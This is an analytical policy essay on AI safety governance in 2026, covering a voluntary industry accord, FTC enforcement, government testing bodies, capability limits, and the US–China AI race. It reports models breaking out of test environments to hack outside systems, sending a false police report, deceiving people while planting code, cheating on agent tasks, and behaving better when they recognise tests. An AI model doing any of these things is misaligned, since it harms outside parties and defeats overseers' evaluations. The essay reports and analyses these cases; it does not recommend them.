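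On 3 December the companies and the administration's Super Intelligence Force agreed on deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by then, according to the White House, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The agreement sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having examined a model.

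The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the agency most likely to act when a company breaks a public promise to provide a safeguard, because the company may be deceiving its customers. The commission has cut back on cases about what AI products can do but still pursues false claims about them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. A broken safety promise would fit the kind of case it still brings.

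Winning would be harder, because the commission would have to show that the promise was specific enough to be false and that it mattered to customers. A promise of "robust internal controls" would probably fail that test. A promise to "hire an external auditor by 31 December" would probably pass, but it is very easy to keep. The penalty for a first offence is usually only an order to stop. Large fines tend to come when a company breaks such an order, as Facebook did before it paid $5 billion in 2019 over its privacy practices.

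The FTC was already investigating AI companies when they signed the accord. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks developers should be liable for harm their products cause. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*, he said that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. His sensible argument does not settle the harder cases of 2026, in which models did things nobody had told them to do.

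Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force and attended the December meeting. If a company missed one of the deadlines, he would have to decide whether to sue over a commitment he had helped arrange. State attorneys general are more independent. Eight of them sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

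Supporters of the accord expect markets to do most of the enforcing. Townhall, a conservative site, argued that a company that releases unsafe AI risks lawsuits, lost customers and an investor backlash. There have been lawsuits, but evidence of an investor backlash is harder to find. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, and in late September, two months after it admitted that its models had attacked another company, it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The valuation might have risen more without the attack, but any penalty was small compared with the growth investors expected.

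The first attempt came in 2023, when the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, to have independent experts carry out some of their security testing. O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that the commitments did not say who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account. Three years later, the companies have a date for hiring auditors, but there is still nobody who can hold them to account.

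### Models that left their test environments

Several of the signers had recent reasons to promise that their models would not break into other systems. In September, two months after disclosing the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said its models had also unexpectedly used federal websites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI said the models saw only public information and did not compromise the sites, as Keith (2026) reported in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta has also disclosed a testing incident, according to Mascellino.

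Most of these incidents seem to have done little damage, but they matter because they happened in test environments, where developers find out whether a model is dangerous. Test environments belong to the first of the accord's four layers. The other three provide ways to report that the first has failed, but they can't replace it. Three rival companies had the same kind of failure within a few months, so carelessness at one of them can't fully explain it.

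The companies handled warnings unevenly. OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety concerns months before the hacking began, according to a New York Times report that Basu cites. Anthropic has a better reputation for safety than most of its rivals, but it took more than two months to tell police in Philadelphia that one of its models had sent them a false murder report, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*.

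A July test by the UK government's AI Security Institute produced a more worrying result. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and deceived real people in the attempt. TRT Haber reported that the institute called this the most serious case of AI deception yet documented, but said no harm resulted.

The institute then reran the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real and uninvolved person did not make it attack less often. Yet when the researchers asked it separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful, so an evaluator who relied on asking the model about its values would have been wrongly reassured.

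The test differed from ordinary use because the model had internet access and the testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking. Anthropic still called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario. They also remarked more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

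People inside the companies have become worried as well. In November, Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is imprecise, and worried employees are probably more willing than contented ones to talk to reporters. Their concerns still matter because they will have to run the accord's first two layers.

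Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. It is right about internal models, and the June order barely covers them. Under that order, a developer provides access before it sends a model to partners, so government testers may never see a model that stays inside the company.

### What the companies have done well

The public would know much less about the incidents of 2026 without the companies' own disclosures. California's SB 53 requires reports of serious incidents, but it defines these mainly as deaths, injuries and a raised risk of catastrophe, so several of the 2026 cases may not have qualified. Some victims might have discovered the intrusions themselves. Even so, Anthropic published four of its own failures, which a company that wanted to hide them would not have done.

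Developers have also held models back even when this put them at some disadvantage. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April, and in late September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. These decisions give some support to Sacks's argument that liability and reputation already make developers careful. However, each company decided for itself what was too dangerous, and neither faced the hardest case, in which a rival is about to release an equally powerful model.

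There is measurable progress too. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), the security start-up Gray Swan gave AI agents 25 scenarios and counted how often they cheated. The results, from early December, cover four of the six companies that signed the accord.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
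| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's result suggests that a developer can make cheating rare in a very capable model. This is especially striking because OpenAI had withheld the previous version of Astra only two months earlier. A rate of 0.8% is still not negligible for a widely used product. If ordinary tasks resembled the tests, it would mean 8,000 cases in every million runs. The rate in ordinary use may differ, because 25 scenarios are a small sample and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it.

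The differences between models are more informative than any single cheating rate. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, although the leaders of all four developers had signed the same document. Even within Google, one model cheated nearly eight times as often as another. A customer can therefore learn almost nothing from a signature about how a particular model will behave. Voluntary standards let careful companies improve but don't hold the others to any minimum, and the minimum standards due in January won't do so either if each company writes its own.

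Part of the gap may arise because Flash models are Google's faster and cheaper line, and a weaker model may cheat because it can't do the task honestly. That explanation is less plausible for Grok 4.7. Whatever the cause, anyone who gives an agent access to a bank account or a company's software would want to know beforehand how often it cheats, but the accord doesn't require developers to publish this. Gray Swan did so voluntarily. Requiring comparable results to be published would be an easy improvement to the accord, and would give customers the information they need to penalise developers whose models cheat.

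### Whether governments can do the testing

If companies should not assess their own systems, the obvious alternative is a government laboratory. The United States and Britain each have one, but neither laboratory can compel a developer to do anything.

The American body is CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing office. Its predecessor started in 2024 with up to $10 million from Congress, which Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together now spend on buildings and equipment about every seven minutes. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to their models. Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. CAISI can evaluate the models it receives and advise their developers, but it can't order them to delay a release.

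The UK AI Security Institute is considerably larger than CAISI. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, and was probably the best-equipped government testing body in the world. But it has even less leverage than CAISI, because most of the developers are in another country.

| | CAISI | UK AI Security Institute | NSA, under the June order |
|---|---|---|---|
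| Main subject | Capabilities and security | Capabilities, safeguards and loss of control | Hacking ability |
| Access | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary framework |
| Results | Partly public | Partly public | Classified |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Governments do have some advantages as testers. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists several that no private company can match, including classified intelligence, secure computers and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A tester needs to know how to make a nerve agent to judge whether a model's advice on it is good enough to be dangerous, and few governments would want a company to hire its own specialists in making nerve agents.

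The NSA has expertise but also a conflict of interest. It protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that finds unknown software flaws is useful for both jobs. The agency is also part of the Pentagon, which wants these models for itself. Putting CAISI in charge would have avoided most of this conflict, although its specialists would have needed access to the same secrets.

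The British incident is a reason to doubt that public testers are inherently safer than companies. The institute's test, like the companies' tests, reached outsiders who had not agreed to take part. The institute then investigated what had happened and published its findings in some detail, which is roughly what one would want from a company in the same position. But a model that can hack has to be tested somewhere very secure, and more staff or legal powers would not be enough to provide that.

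Above all, government testers lack influence over what happens after they test a model. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the June order but said the government must be able "to block the release" of systems that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (*Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*, Hürriyet Daily News). The bills in Congress differ on how to do that.

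### A limit on capability

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a stronger form of self-policing, in which developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence, in the ordinary sense, than surrender human control.

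This would address the main weakness of the accord, which lets each company decide how careful to be. It would also reduce the competitive pressure on a company that wants to slow down, because its rivals would have to stop at the same point. In their July letter, the employees had asked for tools to make such a slowdown possible.

An agreed limit needs an agreed measurement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, before each word, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it gave the N words that actually appeared the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

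(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a score that no developer could go below without showing its safeguards.

Perplexity is attractive as a yardstick because it is a single number, takes little computation to measure, and generally falls as developers use more training compute. Developers can also measure it during training, long before release, so a limit could cover the internal models that employees worry about.

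Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A developer could make a model slightly worse at predicting the test passages without reducing its ability to write software or break into a network.

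Kaplan's most serious objection is that the limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. This stage can make a model much better at long and difficult work without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer that had reached the perplexity limit could keep improving its model with more reinforcement learning. According to Paul Christiano, rewarding models for high scores also teaches them to cheat and deceive. A badly chosen limit could therefore steer companies towards the kind of training that safety researchers fear most.

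Anthropic competes with OpenAI and might lose from a limit that OpenAI designed, but the objection seems right on the technical point. Perplexity is also an odd measure of distance from human ability, since language models have predicted text better than people for years. Tests covering hacking, biology, long tasks and AI research would better measure what matters, but they would be much harder to agree on, because each company would know which tests its own models were about to pass.

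Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to take the measurements, and companies that exceeded the limit would have to face consequences. Nautilus reports that Altman has committed OpenAI to accepting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could check the figures, but the companies could not easily punish each other. Because of antitrust law, they would probably need the government's approval to make the agreement and its help to enforce it.

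## Whether regulation costs a country its lead

A capability limit that American developers agreed to, or that Congress imposed, would not bind Chinese developers. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which soon took first place on a public ranking of models that write website code. David Sacks blamed blocked data centres, state regulations and proposals to require approval before a frontier model is released. He called this "how you lose the AI race", according to News Anyway's *Kimi K3 AI Model Rattles Markets and Splits Expert Opinion* (2026).

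His argument is that rules slow American developers down, that Chinese developers then catch up, and that China's gain does more harm than the rules would have prevented. All three claims have to be true for the argument to work, and whether they are depends a good deal on the kind of rule.

### What rules cost a developer

Some of the best evidence on regulation and innovation comes from French labour law, which puts extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) compared firms on either side of that threshold. According to ITIF (2021), a technology policy think tank, they used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007 and measured innovation by patent applications.

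A firm just below the threshold, with 48 employees for example, has a reason not to grow, and so less reason to invent something that would make it grow. The share of firms that innovated fell sharply just below the threshold, and those firms also responded less than others when demand for their products rose. In a working-paper version, the economists estimated that the regulation lowered innovation across the French economy by about 5.4%.

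The loss was entirely in incremental innovation, meaning improvements to existing technology. Radical inventions, which the economists identified from later citations and the novelty of the patent's text, did not decline. In their brief for the Cato Institute, they suggest this is because a firm that decides to cross the threshold wants an invention that will take it well past 50 employees.

European data-protection law, which took effect in May 2018, is a closer comparison because it affected technology companies directly. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the European Union and the United States before and after that date. In an early version of their study, the number of European deals fell by about 18% relative to American ones, and the average deal shrank by about 40%, with young firms affected most. Another group of economists followed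 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones, though many of the apps that left had few users.

These effects are large, but they are a poor guide to how regulation would affect frontier developers. A French firm can avoid the labour rules by stopping at 49 employees, but a frontier developer could avoid the main duties in California's SB 53 only by staying below the law's computing or revenue threshold, which would mean giving up its current business.

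The cost of paperwork is also tiny compared with what these companies spend. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and nobody seems to have reliably measured yet what it or the EU AI Act costs a frontier developer. But even if compliance cost $50 million a year, enough to employ about 150 well-paid specialists, Meta spent that much on buildings and equipment every four hours in the first nine months of 2026. The same amount would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue in May.

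Even if regulation hurts only incremental innovation, as one French result suggests, it could still slow frontier AI, because much of the progress in AI comes from a long series of small improvements to data, training methods and software.

Rules that delay a model's release are a more serious concern. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional suspension and a final one could together keep a model off the market for 135 days. That is most of a six-month lead, although the suspensions would apply to a single company's model in an emergency and would not necessarily stop the company from training its next one. The export controls of June 2026 kept Anthropic's Fable 5 from customers for 18 days. During that time the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which matched the agentic abilities of Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).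 A programmer in Berlin or Jakarta could download GLM-5.2 while Fable 5 was unavailable.

Sacks is probably wrong about disclosure laws, but he is probably right that blocking a release weakens a country's lead. A cap on training compute would slow developers, as intended, but studies of French patents can't be used to estimate by how much.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models range from almost nothing to nine months or more. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and measures how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* does the same for hacking ability. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports figures from the UK AI Security Institute, and the business site Inc. Russia reports an estimate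 by NIST, the US standards agency. Mozilla, a software non-profit, based its estimate on the length of tasks models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Several of these compare open models with closed ones, but the best open models are mostly Chinese and the best closed ones American.

| Estimate | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
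| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| NIST, via Inc. Russia | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, via NDTV | Chinese open models and closed frontier models | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
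| Mozilla, via Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, by length of task | To September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Barry | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking only | Second half of 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. In October the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, because DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's scored 83.4, according to *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026). But when the leading models answer most questions correctly, their scores are close regardless of their other abilities. In July, when Kimi K3 led the coding ranking, the American and British government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%,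 according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

Public tests also make trailing labs look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. This can happen without cheating. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that many labs buy training data aimed at the tests where they trail their rivals, and it expects the resulting Chinese model to be narrower than its American rivals.

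The date of the measurement matters too, because progress comes in jumps when companies release new models. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability just after its release and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, though part of that difference came from a change in the tests. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which gives these scores, suggests that the gap may grow to nine months, a projection based on bad news about Chinese labs' chips and data.

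A reasonable estimate from this evidence is that American models available to the public lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. American companies also keep strong models to themselves for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead.

### Chips, money and people

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank cited by ChinaTalk, estimates that American labs have roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as Chinese labs, even counting what Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, the institute thinks this advantage alone should put American labs about 13 months ahead. The actual gap is surprisingly small by comparison.

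Export controls are one reason for the difference in computing, though Washington has applied them inconsistently. The Trump administration opposed state safety laws for fear of losing to China, but in the same months it licensed sales of the chips China most lacked. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments. Commerce did not issue a rule against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in foreign data centres until 16 November.

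The rental curbs may already be working. Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases because it lost access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, but Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT is rated at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, however, thinks China's progress, which comes partly from learning to use domestic hardware well, raises doubts about whether the controls are useful. The controls could be slowing China and encouraging its chip industry at the same time.

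The United States has an even larger advantage in money. Private AI investment was $285.9 billion there and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as reported in The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out public money, which matters more in China. Even so, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*.

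The United States and China are most closely matched in talent. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in America. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that of 100 such researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. Salaries at Chinese labs are about an eighth of American ones, and a shortage of chips leaves researchers less free to try ideas. Qian also argues that China's larger electricity supply is not a decisive advantage, because power is of little use without advanced chips.

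### Distillation

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic forbid competitors to distil their models, which means training new models on their models' answers, as Toner (2026) explained to a Senate committee. Distillation saves the new model's developer much of the expensive trial and error that went into the original. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that in one experiment, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

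In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models, or training their own models on the outputs of American ones, on an industrial scale. The agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls the practice "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy and says Beijing was probably aware of it. The companies allegedly spread their requests across several providers and used a grey market of resellers to avoid detection, and bought subscriptions in bulk to save money. That month Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

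Several of China's leading labs deny that they owe their progress to distillation, and the Chinese embassy called an earlier White House accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) argues that American companies routinely distil each other's models and that nobody has stolen any weights. Both points may be true, but they concern whether distillation is fair, and a country's lead depends on how much it helps. The agencies' word "core" probably overstates that help. The agencies count billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), whereas developers train large models on trillions. The copied material is unusually valuable, but a lab can use it only if it already knows how to build a model. DeepSeek has also made important advances in efficiency that American labs have since used.

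The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation saves China about six and a half months, but this estimate rests on very little direct evidence. Saif Khan told Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without distillation, but he has written for the institute on this subject, so his figure is not independent support.

The next year will provide a better test of the institute's estimate, because Anthropic and OpenAI now hide more of their models' reasoning and look harder for suspicious accounts. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, at a possible cost of 5% to 7% of its revenue, far more than any disclosure law is likely to cost it. Distillers can still see which actions a model takes when it writes software, so the benefit may not last. If the Chinese labs fall further behind anyway, the institute's estimate will look about right.

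### If American developers slowed down

If the estimates above are roughly right, China's pace depends partly on America's, so Chinese labs would also slow down if American labs did, unless they could make the same advances on their own. ChinaTalk considers a rule that would make American companies test each new model for six more months before releasing it. Chinese labs would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap in underlying ability might hardly change and could even widen.

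A cap on compute would reduce the lead more. If a sixteenfold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. American labs that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead, not half of it. This assumes that the old relationship between compute and ability still holds, and that the cut happens once. If Congress froze American compute while China's kept growing, the loss would increase every year.

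China's dependence may also be temporary. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming reportedly banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly because copying Claude would let it approach Claude but hardly surpass it. A Chinese lab that followed this policy would progress more slowly at first but be harder to stay ahead of later. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, is concerned that once models speed up AI research itself, a country that has nearly caught up may be able to keep advancing without copying anyone. This is a good reason to protect American models from distillation, but a weaker reason to avoid testing them, since a model is very hard to distil before it reaches the public.

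### China's rules for its own companies

Since August 2023, China has required something close to the pre-approval that Sacks used Kimi K3 to argue against. Before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

An official technical standard from 2024 sets out the tests. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and stolen trade secrets, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones. Since September 2025 companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound.

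Chinese labs have stayed within months of the frontier under these rules, with a fraction of the computing power, so compulsory testing before release is at least compatible with fast progress. The tests may still have slowed China, since nobody can observe what Moonshot would have done without them. The rules also omit much of what American bills would cover. They mainly restrict what chatbots say about politics, and they do not apply to research that a company does not release to the public, so a lab can train whatever it likes.

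They have not produced especially safe models either. Kimi K3 came sixth overall but 33rd on ethics and 70th on judging inappropriate content in a test by a Nikkei publication and the American company Weights & Biases, according to UDN's *日、美合作AI實力調查 中國Kimi K3排名第6*. The Chinese example is therefore good evidence against the claim that any approval system makes a country fall behind, but it does little to support adopting this one.

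### How rivalry lowers safety

Whether China's gain would be worse than an accident is partly a question of values, but a small mathematical model helps to separate the values from the strategy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

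A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so it expects to gain εse/µ. It also expects to lose ε/n, the extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

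s = µ/(en), or 1 if that is larger than 1.

With two teams and µ = 1, an enmity of 0.5 leads both to choose complete safety, and there is no disaster. At an enmity of 1, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and there is an even chance of disaster. Each team then has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both agreed to complete safety. But if one team stays at 1, the other can gain by dropping to 0.8. It then wins 68% of the time and avoids disaster in 80% of those cases, for an expected payoff of 0.54. Adding competitors lowers safety further. With five teams, even an enmity of 0.5 reduces it to 0.4.

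Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but their assumptions can be used to calculate what happens if a law requires one team, A, to maintain complete safety while its rival, B, chooses its own level of safety. In the table, µ and enmity both stay at 1.

| | Neither team bound | Only A bound |
|---|---|---|
| A's safety | 0.5 | 1 |
| B's safety | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| B's chance of winning | 50% | 67% |
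| Chance of disaster | 50% | 12% |
| A's expected result | 0.25 | 0.33 |

A loses the race more often but is still better off, because B no longer has to take such risks to win. A is worse off, however, if it thinks a rival's success is worse than a disaster. When both sides have an enmity of 1.5, a level the paper leaves out, a law that binds only A lowers A's expected result from 0.08 to −0.04. In this model, someone who would rather risk a catastrophe than see China build the first superintelligence should oppose one-sided regulation. Most people who warn about China have never said whether they hold that view.

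The paper also considers teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, so a larger lead allows more caution. This supports Dario Amodei's view that a long lead gives democracies room to slow down, but only if the leader uses the lead for safety, which it never will if it always wants to be further ahead. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead of China would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

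Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. It assumes that the race ends when one team wins, but real developers overtake each other every few months, and Chinese labs soon offer something similar. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, although a company in ninth place can release a dangerous AI system. The teams in the model choose once, without talking to or inspecting each other, whereas governments can negotiate and carry out inspections. Finally, the model assumes that all safety work slows developers down, but some of it, such as stopping an agent from cheating on its tasks, makes the product better.

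The case for regulation is weakened most by competitors who trail the leader but still release capable models. If Chinese labs publish models about six months behind the frontier, anyone can soon download most of the capabilities that an American law kept off the market, often with weaker safeguards. An American rule acting alone could give people time to repair software or prepare hospitals, but it could not stop a dangerous capability from eventually becoming available. That delay may still be worthwhile. It would be longer if Chinese labs had fewer American models to learn from, and much longer if Beijing adopted a similar rule.

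### Whether safe models spread faster

Supporters of regulation reply that a country leads in AI by using it, and that people use AI they trust. A hospital or an army will hesitate to rely on a model that sometimes invents facts, so rules that make models dependable could help American companies win customers. A serious accident might also lead to much cruder laws. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing down is worthwhile, but they worry that a backlash could produce broad bans on new data centres.

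Evidence from the market supports this argument less well. On OpenRouter, a service that sends programmers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used models in August 2026 were Chinese. Kimi K3 costs about half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its poor marks for ethics have not obviously put customers off. But closed models took 96% of the service's revenue between May and September 2025, so some customers pay a great deal for something better, probably for ability and reliability.

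With or without a law, companies can expect a commercial reward for preventing failures that customers notice and will pay to avoid, such as a model deleting the wrong file. They can expect very little for making sure a model won't help a stranger make a virus, because hardly any customer can tell whether it would, and the stranger's victims are not customers. A rival that skips this work can sell its model for less.
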